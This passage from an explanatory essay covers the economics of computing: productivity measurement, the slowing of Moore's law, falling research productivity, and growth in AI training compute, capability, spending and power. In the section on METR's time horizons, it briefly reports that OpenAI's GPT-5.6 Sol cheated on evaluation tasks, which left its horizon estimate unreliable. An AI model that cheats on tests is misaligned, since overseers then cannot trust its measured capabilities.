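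By a rough calculation, even a large error in computer prices would have had little effect on measured growth. Computer makers produced about 1.1 percent of business output between 1974 and 1995, so underestimating the annual growth of their output by 10 percentage points would have lowered measured growth in total output by only about 0.1 points. Errors in measuring services could matter more, because services make up much more of the economy. But statisticians struggled to measure services before 1973 too, so these errors can explain the slowdown only if they grew. Oliner and Sichel also allowed for substantial unmeasured output from computers and still found that computers contributed modestly to growth.

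Measurement errors can also exaggerate growth. Byrne and colleagues cited an estimate that about an eighth of the rise in productivity growth after 1995 came from mistakes in measuring export and import prices. In the other direction, they thought the official index had substantially understated the fall in chip prices in the years before 2013. They also questioned official figures in which the prices of products such as navigation and medical equipment mostly rose even though the chips inside them were getting cheaper.

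### Delay while firms reorganise

Firms may need years to learn how to use a new technology. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts. Factory owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and move into cheaper single-storey buildings. Public power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

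Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that optimism about a technology can be justified even when productivity statistics are disappointing, if firms are still reorganising to use it. They call the pattern a "productivity J-curve" because measured productivity first dips and then rises. Suppose a firm with 100 workers producing 100 units takes ten of them off production to redesign its methods around computers. Measured output falls by a tenth, because official statistics mostly don't count better methods as output. Later, the new methods let the original 100 workers produce 115 units. Productivity appears to jump, partly because the statistics also leave out the earlier investment that made the gain possible.

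Official statistics left out much of this investment, which includes spending on methods, brands and research. Oliner and colleagues cite an estimate that the omitted spending was about $1 trillion a year in 2000 to 2003, nearly as much as the business investment the statistics included. When they added assets of this kind to their accounts, estimated productivity growth rose for the late 1990s and fell for the years after 2000, as the J-curve would suggest. But they had no direct data on these assets for the whole period and inferred their growth mainly from firms' spending on IT. The result therefore rests largely on the assumption that firms reorganise when they buy computers, and is weak evidence that they did.

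Delay explains the timing of the gains better than their size. It helps explain why productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s, more than a decade after the personal computer arrived, but firms in the 1980s also had too few computers to change national growth much. Syverson, in *Will history repeat itself?*, found that productivity growth during electrification also slowed after an initial surge and then sped up again. A single precedent is weak evidence that computers will follow the same pattern, though some analysts now see signs of a new surge, and one quoted by Ma (2026) credits AI with a large contribution to it.

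Steam took longer than computing to affect growth. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports Crafts's finding that steam's gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the British economy. James Watt had patented his improved engine about 60 years before, in 1769. American productivity growth picked up about 25 years after the first microprocessor. Computing also contributed more. Even in the slow years from 1974 to 1995, IT added 0.77 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, about twice the growth of British output per worker from all causes between 1770 and 1830.

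## 2004 to 2026: the slowing of Moore's law and the rising cost of continuing it

Around 2004, as the revival in American productivity was ending, chipmakers could no longer make transistors smaller and faster without producing more heat. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, but each increase added less speed and took more money and research.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Dennard scaling worked because engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors. By the early 2000s they could hardly lower it further, because transistors leaked too much current when switched off.

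The power that a transistor uses for switching depends on its capacitance, which is the charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt:

power = capacitance × voltage² × switches per second

In the earlier example, the new chip had twice as many transistors as the old one and ran 1.41 times as fast, but still used 10 watts because the voltage had fallen. If the voltage stays the same, the lower capacitance of the smaller transistors only offsets their faster switching, so each transistor uses as much power as before and the new chip needs 20 watts. After five such generations, a chip would need 320 watts, all of which would turn to heat in the same area.

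Chipmakers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the stall to about 2006. The clock speed of the fastest desktop chips rose 400-fold in the two decades before 2000, but has risen only about fourfold since.

Instead, designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, known as cores, on each chip. Two cores can run two programs at once, but they can't speed up a program whose steps have to happen in order. If a tenth of a program's work can't be divided, eight cores run it 4.7 times as fast as one, and no number of cores can run it more than ten times as fast.

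Designers also built more chips for particular kinds of work. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made for drawing video games. They do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and most of the computation in AI models is of this kind.

### The cost of ordinary computing

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's history of computing costs to 2022. They measured performance with three versions of a standard set of tests, which includes programs for tasks such as file compression, chess and weather forecasting. Some scores measure how quickly a computer finishes one task, and others measure throughput, the number of tasks it finishes in a given time. Each version has its own scale, so to compare scores across versions, Coyle and Hampton looked for computers that had been tested on two of them. One server scored 83 on the 2006 version and 9.86 on the 2017 version, so a point on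 the newer scale is worth about 8.4 points on the older one.

They matched these scores to chip prices from three websites, adjusted for inflation, and fitted a line that could bend in 2005 and 2015:

log₁₀(cost) = a + b₁ × year + b₂ × (years since 2005) + b₃ × (years since 2015)

The last two terms are zero before their starting dates, so the yearly change in cost is b₁ at first, b₁ + b₂ from 2005 and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ from 2015. The table gives the results as ordinary percentages. The figures for ordinary processors are averages of four kinds of score.

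| Period | Ordinary processors: fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve | GPUs: fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36 percent | 1.5 years | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 19 percent | 3.4 years | 28 percent (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3 percent | 21 years | 17 percent |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in the cost of computing slowed only after the mid-2010s. Throughput scores fit that date, because they kept improving at roughly the old pace until about 2015. But the cost of computing on ordinary processors was already falling more slowly after 2005.

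This makes the timing less clear-cut than their argument about productivity assumes. They reason that computing can't explain the productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s because its own slowdown came ten years later, so the obstacle is more likely to be how firms organise themselves. Hardware's small share of income is a better reason to doubt that computing was responsible. With a share of about 1 percent, even a drop of 20 percentage points in the growth of computing would take only about 0.2 points off economic growth.

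The 3 percent figure for recent years is also somewhat uncertain, because the results differ widely across the four scores. The cost of computing fell by about 9 percent a year on average on three of them, but rose by 15 percent a year on the fourth, which measures how fast a chip finishes a single task involving decimals. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work raised the price of chips that do well on the fourth score, and that shortages after 2020 raised it further.

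After 2015, the combined cost of GPUs and ordinary processors fell by an estimated 4, 13 or 17 percent a year, depending on the assumption about how much people use each. The estimates rely on three different assumptions because they were made without data on actual use.

### Graphics processors and AI chips

Progress has been much faster for AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought about 49 percent more computing each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this as the current rate in November 2026. To make the estimate, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of all the chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them.

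Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent a year is uncertain because it depends on this one change, and its range is 36 to 66 percent. A longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years, or 49 percent a year.

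Prices reflect profits as well as technology. Epoch AI values Google's own chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. On this basis, one of Google's chips offers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar would rise without any technical progress.

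Part of the gain in speed comes from using shorter numbers. Scientific programs often store each number in 64 binary digits, or bits, but AI models can work with 16, 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once. According to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, GPU performance doubles about every 1.08 years. But this rate comes from comparing 16-bit operations on older chips with 4-bit operations on newer ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison makes progress look almost twice as fast as it was, and that designers can't keep removing bits. Epoch AI adjusts for the length of the numbers by multiplying operations by bits, so four 4-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation.

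Del Sozzo and colleagues measured each format separately in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025.

| Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.4 years |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.7 years |
| 64-bit operations per second | 2.1 to 3.8 years |
| Memory size and speed | 3.3 to 3.4 years |
| Price of a chip | 5 years |
| Power use of a chip | 15 years |

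Because prices rose too, these figures imply that 16-bit performance per dollar doubled only about every two years. Estimates also depend on which chips are included. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives a slower rate for AI hardware in general. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that such broad surveys give too much weight to chips that few people use.

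Memory has become a bottleneck. At the rates in the table, 16-bit arithmetic speeds up about 127-fold in ten years and memory only about eightfold. To keep a chip busy, a program must then do 16 times as many calculations with each number it fetches. Growth in peak arithmetic speed can therefore overstate growth in useful work, though it can also understate it. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

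Comparing the P100 with the GB300 shows roughly where the gains came from. The GB300 performs about 800 times as many raw operations per second, counting 16-bit operations on the P100 and 4-bit operations on the GB300. The shorter numbers account for a factor of four. By Nvidia's specifications, the transistor count rose from 15.3 billion to 208 billion, or about 14-fold. That leaves a factor of about 15, which comes mostly from chip design. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. The first version did 64 multiplications and additions in one clock cycle, where an ordinary core does one. The three factors overlap, since shorter numbers also make it easier to fit more circuits on a chip, but more transistors clearly explain only a small part of the increase.

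### The research behind each doubling

Chipmakers kept up the pace of Moore's law by spending more on research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated how much more each doubling required. They define research productivity as the rate of improvement per researcher:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average income of college-educated men. If a company spends $50 million in a year when that average income is $50,000, it has 1,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money pays for equipment. Dividing by income ensures that higher salaries don't look like additional research.

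The paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 chip-equipment makers. For conglomerates such as Samsung, it counted only part of the research budget, in proportion to the share of the company's patents that were in semiconductors. On this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, which halves it about every ten years.

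The factor of 18 depends heavily on which research spending is counted. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report only an eightfold rise when they weight each company's research by its share of semiconductor patents, and a 26-fold rise with a broader measure. For Intel alone, the increase is 347-fold. Their January 2017 draft put the main estimate at 75-fold.

They found similar declines in most other fields. The figures below come from the working paper.

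| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8 percent |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9 percent |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2 percent |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3 percent |
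| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5 percent |
| Heart disease, all publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | −3.7 percent |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | −10.1 percent |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1 percent |

For diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of publications or clinical trials, and results by years of life saved. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Productivity in cancer research had risen until the mid-1980s, however, so ideas can become easier to find before they become harder to find. For the whole economy, they compared research spending with TFP growth and estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

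Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, but chips also improved far more. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues use a version of Jones's idea production function:

A'/A = α·A^(−β)·S

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. (In the earlier notation, β is 1 − φ, with λ equal to one.) They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of transistors therefore makes the next doubling about 15 percent harder, while each doubling of the economy's technology makes the next more than ten times as hard. By this measure, exponential growth was easier to sustain in chips than in any other field they studied.

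Even so, the pace depends on research effort continuing to rise. If chipmakers stopped increasing it, the equation implies that the doubling time would lengthen from two years to about 3.4 years within a decade and 4.8 years within two decades.

### Objections and replies

Researchers disagree about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the number added per year grew more than a millionfold while the number of researchers grew 18-fold.

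Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their question is how much research it takes to sustain exponential growth. This answers the objection for chips, because Moore's law is a claim about exponential growth. It also means that the paper's title is broader than the data can support. They concede that a title asking whether exponential growth is getting harder would in some ways be more accurate.

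Guzey and colleagues also listed four adjustments that together could reverse the result:

- Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise in effort from 18-fold to eightfold.
- If half of that research now goes into products such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is fourfold.
- If the most talented people left for software, and the average researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears.
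- If older, more bureaucratic companies make researchers half as effective, finding ideas has become twice as easy.

The first adjustment is based on data, but the others are guesses. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it implausible that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. Clancy calculates in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that, for research productivity not to have fallen, the share of chip research aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to drop from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015.

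The blog Nintil repeated the calculation without companies that mainly design chips, counting only equipment makers and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs. Their effective research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, a faster yearly increase than in the main estimate. TSMC was taking over production from other companies during those years, so its spending probably grew faster than the industry's. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the decline to design work or Intel's inefficiency. The evidence that each doubling takes more research is strong, although the factor of 18 could easily be off by half or more.

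The estimates for medicine and the whole economy are weaker. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) attributes the apparent decline in drug research productivity to errors in counting research. The number of other kinds of medical publications has roughly doubled since 2010, while their average quality has fallen by several measures, so counting papers can exaggerate how much research effort has grown.

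TFP is also a poor measure of ideas. Guzey and colleagues note that US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, even though the country had not lost technological knowledge in that time.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead of relying on total factor productivity (TFP). It tracks all US firms that patent over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents for a given amount of research rose. Firms with more patent growth also had faster productivity growth, and that link stayed fairly steady, but firms' growth after accounting for patents declined. The magazine Asterisk reports that breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, tripled per research dollar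 after 1977. Asterisk suggests that the problem lies in markets, because productive firms no longer take customers from less productive ones as readily as they once did.

Firms may have become quicker to patent, although the results for breakthroughs make this less likely to be the whole explanation. If Fort and colleagues are right, more research alone would do less for economic growth than Bloom and colleagues' figures imply. Fort and colleagues' finding matters little for Moore's law, which is measured by counting transistors and doesn't depend on how well firms sell their inventions.

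### Manufacturing in 2026

TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025 (the name no longer refers to a physical dimension). By TSMC's own figures, the new process fits about 15 percent more transistors into a given area of a typical chip than the improved 3-nanometre process of two years earlier, whereas the pace of Moore's law would have doubled the number.

Such a small gain makes each transistor cheaper only if the cost of processing a slice of silicon rises by less than 15 percent. Chipmakers don't publish these costs, so outsiders can't be sure that transistors are still getting cheaper. The equipment, however, is getting more expensive. The finest lines require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML is the only supplier, and its newest model costs nearly $400 million, roughly twice as much as the standard one. In March 2025 TSMC raised its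 planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, or on the order of $20 billion per factory.

Lithography also limits the size of a chip, because the machine can expose only a small area of silicon at a time. Nvidia's largest chips had reached that limit, so Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon in its Blackwell generation. Splitting a chip also reduces waste because, as Moore explained in 1965, a chip with more components is more likely to contain a faulty one. In the earlier example, each component has a 1 percent chance of failing and a chip with 100 components costs $10 to make. Only 37 percent of the chips work, so each working chip costs $27. If the manufacturer makes two halves at $5 each and discards the faulty ones before joining them, a working pair costs about $17, plus the cost of joining.

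That last step is known as packaging. AI chips sit next to high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and this memory, rather than the processors, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. As manufacturers shifted production towards AI, ordinary memory became scarce too, and its price rose steeply from late 2025 after decades of rapid decline.

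### Which versions of Moore's law have survived

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on which version people mean.

| Version | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smaller transistors run faster without extra heat | Ended around 2004 |
| Each transistor gets cheaper | Uncertain for the newest processes |
| Transistors on one piece of silicon double every two years | Slowed to about 2.9 years (Nvidia, 2016–2024) |
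| Transistors in one packaged chip double every two years | Continued, at about 2.1 years (Nvidia, 2016–2024) |
| Ordinary computing per dollar | Slowed sharply after 2005 and again after 2015 |
| AI computing per dollar | Continued, doubling every 1.7 years |

Growth in computing per dollar, the measure that matters most for AI, relies on sources of progress that engineers can't use indefinitely. They can cut the numbers used in calculations from 16 bits to 4, but can then halve them only twice more. They can replace general-purpose circuits with specialised ones, but most of that gain comes only once. Joining more pieces of silicon puts more transistors in a package without making each transistor cheaper. Without another change like the one from vacuum tubes to transistors, growth in AI computing per dollar will depend increasingly on finer transistors, which are now improving more slowly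 than at any time since Moore made his forecast.

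## 2010 to 2026: the growth of AI computing and AI capability

AI developers have increased their use of computing much faster than chips have improved. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it grows about 2.7 million-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law.

Growth has been even faster for large language models, the AI systems that work with text. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest ones has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Companies often keep their figures secret, so the true rate could be between fourfold and sixfold. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

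### Spending, chips and time

The cost of training the largest language models has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Because the factors multiply, we compare their logarithms to find each one's share of the growth. Spending accounts for about three quarters and cheaper computing for the rest.

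More money can pay for more chips or more time on each chip. Epoch AI separated the two in data on large models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40 percent |
| Longer training | 1.53-fold | 33 percent |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27 percent |

Developers can't lengthen training indefinitely, because a rival who starts later gets better chips and better methods. Suppose a company has to finish by a fixed date and can't upgrade during the run. The useful computing it gets is proportional to:

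length of run × e^(g × start date)

Starting a training run earlier gives it more time but commits it to worse chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate of g per year, these two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI assumes that computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and that methods improve threefold a year. So g is ln(1.35 × 3), or about 1.4, and the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months.

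Training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach that limit around May 2027, although the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If it triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the computing. A common estimate for language models is threefold growth a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

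Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by fitting one equation to many models, with training compute and release date as separate inputs. Any improvement over time that compute can't explain counts as algorithmic progress. The result is a remainder, like TFP in growth accounting, so it also includes better training data and measurement errors. A more direct method is to find a new model that performs as well as an older one and compare their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports reductions of twofold to 400-fold a year by this method, with a median of about tenfold. The paper had few suitable models to compare and describes the method as unreliable.

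*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses experiments and extrapolations to account for about a 3,360-fold gain from better algorithms, well short of the 22,000-fold gain over a decade that an earlier study had estimated. The largest factor, 352, came from replacing an older design, which read text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6.

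The transformer's advantage grows with scale, and the factor of 352 applies to the large training runs of 2023. Part of the measured efficiency gain therefore depended on growth in training compute, and would probably slow if that growth slowed. The threefold annual gain is also an average over a few large jumps, so it is unreliable for predicting any particular year.

Some researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts annual growth at 4.5-fold for compute and threefold for efficiency, so effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. The paper multiplies this by three to account for work after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, which brings the total to more than 30-fold a year. This last factor is an informal estimate from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude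 models.

### The length of task a model can complete

These figures describe what goes into a model. Most tests of a model's capability have a maximum score, so they can't show whether capability grows exponentially. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

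METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, from looking up a fact to work that takes an expert more than a day. Software engineers attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, usually about four attempts per task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and a program scores the results. Each model then attempts the tasks several times. To find its horizon, METR fits a curve to the results:

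ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model takes. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would complete eight-hour tasks 33 percent of the time and one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time.

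METR puts the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. It estimates five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The growth rate depends on which models the trend includes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

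The middle row is the most useful for judging current progress, since the last row covers too few models and too short a time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks and warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's plot as four months and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

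### How good the measure is

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This would hardly affect the trend if the error were the same for short and long tasks. But it may differ, because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, and nobody outside METR can check that without more data.

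The older tasks are also too easy to measure the best models well. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ranged from under three hours to over 12. According to METR (2026), correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but affected earlier ones less. Cheating caused a much larger problem in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable.

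Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks longer than METR's could also be unusually easy or hard. The paper also found that in 83 percent of cases a model either succeeds at a given task every time or fails every time, while METR's curve would predict about 60 percent. A 50 percent horizon thus mostly means that a model can do about half the tasks of that length, and less often that it has an even chance at each one.

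How long a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for AI only in some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which it predicted AI success poorly, one by METR on understanding video and one by other researchers on a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR's trend is strong evidence about software, but other kinds of work may not follow it.

### Linear or exponential

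Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical method to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so that models which took different tests can be compared on one scale. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before they answer. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

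Epoch AI describes the recent growth as linear, while METR describes growth in task length as exponential. Both can be right about the same progress. Take an imaginary series of models in which the horizon doubles every four months, and the odds of completing a task double with it:

| Months | Horizon | Ability score | Chance of completing an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 11 percent |
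| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 20 percent |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 33 percent |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 50 percent |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 67 percent |
| 20 | 32 hours | 5 | 80 percent |
| 24 | 64 hours | 6 | 89 percent |

All three columns describe the same models. The horizon grows exponentially, and the ability score grows by one point each time. The success rate rises faster and faster, then more slowly as it approaches 100 percent.

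Real data fit this pattern almost exactly. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated an ability score for each model, the scores lined up nearly perfectly with the logarithms of METR's horizons. A change of pace is more informative than the shape of either curve because it appears on both scales. If the ability score starts rising twice as fast, the horizon starts doubling in half the time.

A period of exponential growth may also be the start of a curve that later levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that METR's data show exponential growth and notes that METR compared the exponential curve with only two alternatives, a straight line and a hyperbola. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that compounding growth usually reaches some limit eventually. METR's results from November show no levelling off so far, but curves that later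 differ greatly can look alike in their early years.

Results from real work are less impressive than those from tests. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. The task lengths that benchmarks imply for 80 percent success were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the gap may come from how people divide up their work, since researchers who hand over an hour's work at a time will never record a success on a week-long task. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the amount of work a company could hand over.

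METR's own update suggests that AI models have weak judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This method works best when a program can check the answer quickly, but few programs can check whether a new research direction is good.

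### Money and chips

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will rise about 3,000-fold in five years. With costs growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run would then cost over 500 times as much as it does now.

Money will soon limit the growth of AI computing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). They plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026 (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, 2026), an increase of 80 percent in a year. At that rate, the four companies would spend $7.9 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Their spending would equal all of today's GDP in about six years, so its growth has to slow well before then.

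Leading AI companies can increase their computing faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and because prices are falling, the amount they buy is growing roughly fivefold. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the companies' share should double about every year, which would take it from a quarter of the total to all of it in two years. After that, Epoch AI points out, their growth would depend on how fast the world can make chips, and investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

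If spending on AI eventually grew by only 5 percent a year and chips kept improving at their recent pace, the amount of computing would grow by 56 percent a year, doubling every 19 months instead of every five. Capability growth would slow less, because algorithms would still improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in METR's horizons and compute for the rest. On that basis, the doubling time of the horizons would lengthen from a little over four months to about seven. It would lengthen further if algorithmic progress also slowed without larger training runs.

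### Power and data

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency estimate reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that the total would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit growth (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and companies won't build all of them.

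The projected increase for AI is equivalent to about 44 gigawatts of continuous power. The largest data centres now draw close to one gigawatt. How long this supply could support growth in training depends on how fast training's power use rises. If training runs stay the same length and chips keep improving at the pace of Nvidia's recent generations, with about 57 percent more operations per watt each year, increasing training compute fivefold each year would require 3.2 times as much power as the year before.

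If the largest training run drew 100 megawatts in late 2026, its equivalent in late 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the whole increase. Two years later, it would need more than 100 gigawatts. If the 2026 run drew a gigawatt, its equivalent a little over three years later would need more than 44 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030. Under the agency's figures, that is possible only if the largest runs start well below a gigawatt and few companies attempt them, or if chip efficiency improves faster than it has so far. Fivefold growth could hardly continue much beyond 2030 under those figures. Developers could spread a run over several sites to ease the load on local grids, but this would not reduce the total power needed.

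Companies can build data centres fairly quickly once they have the power. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, and the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

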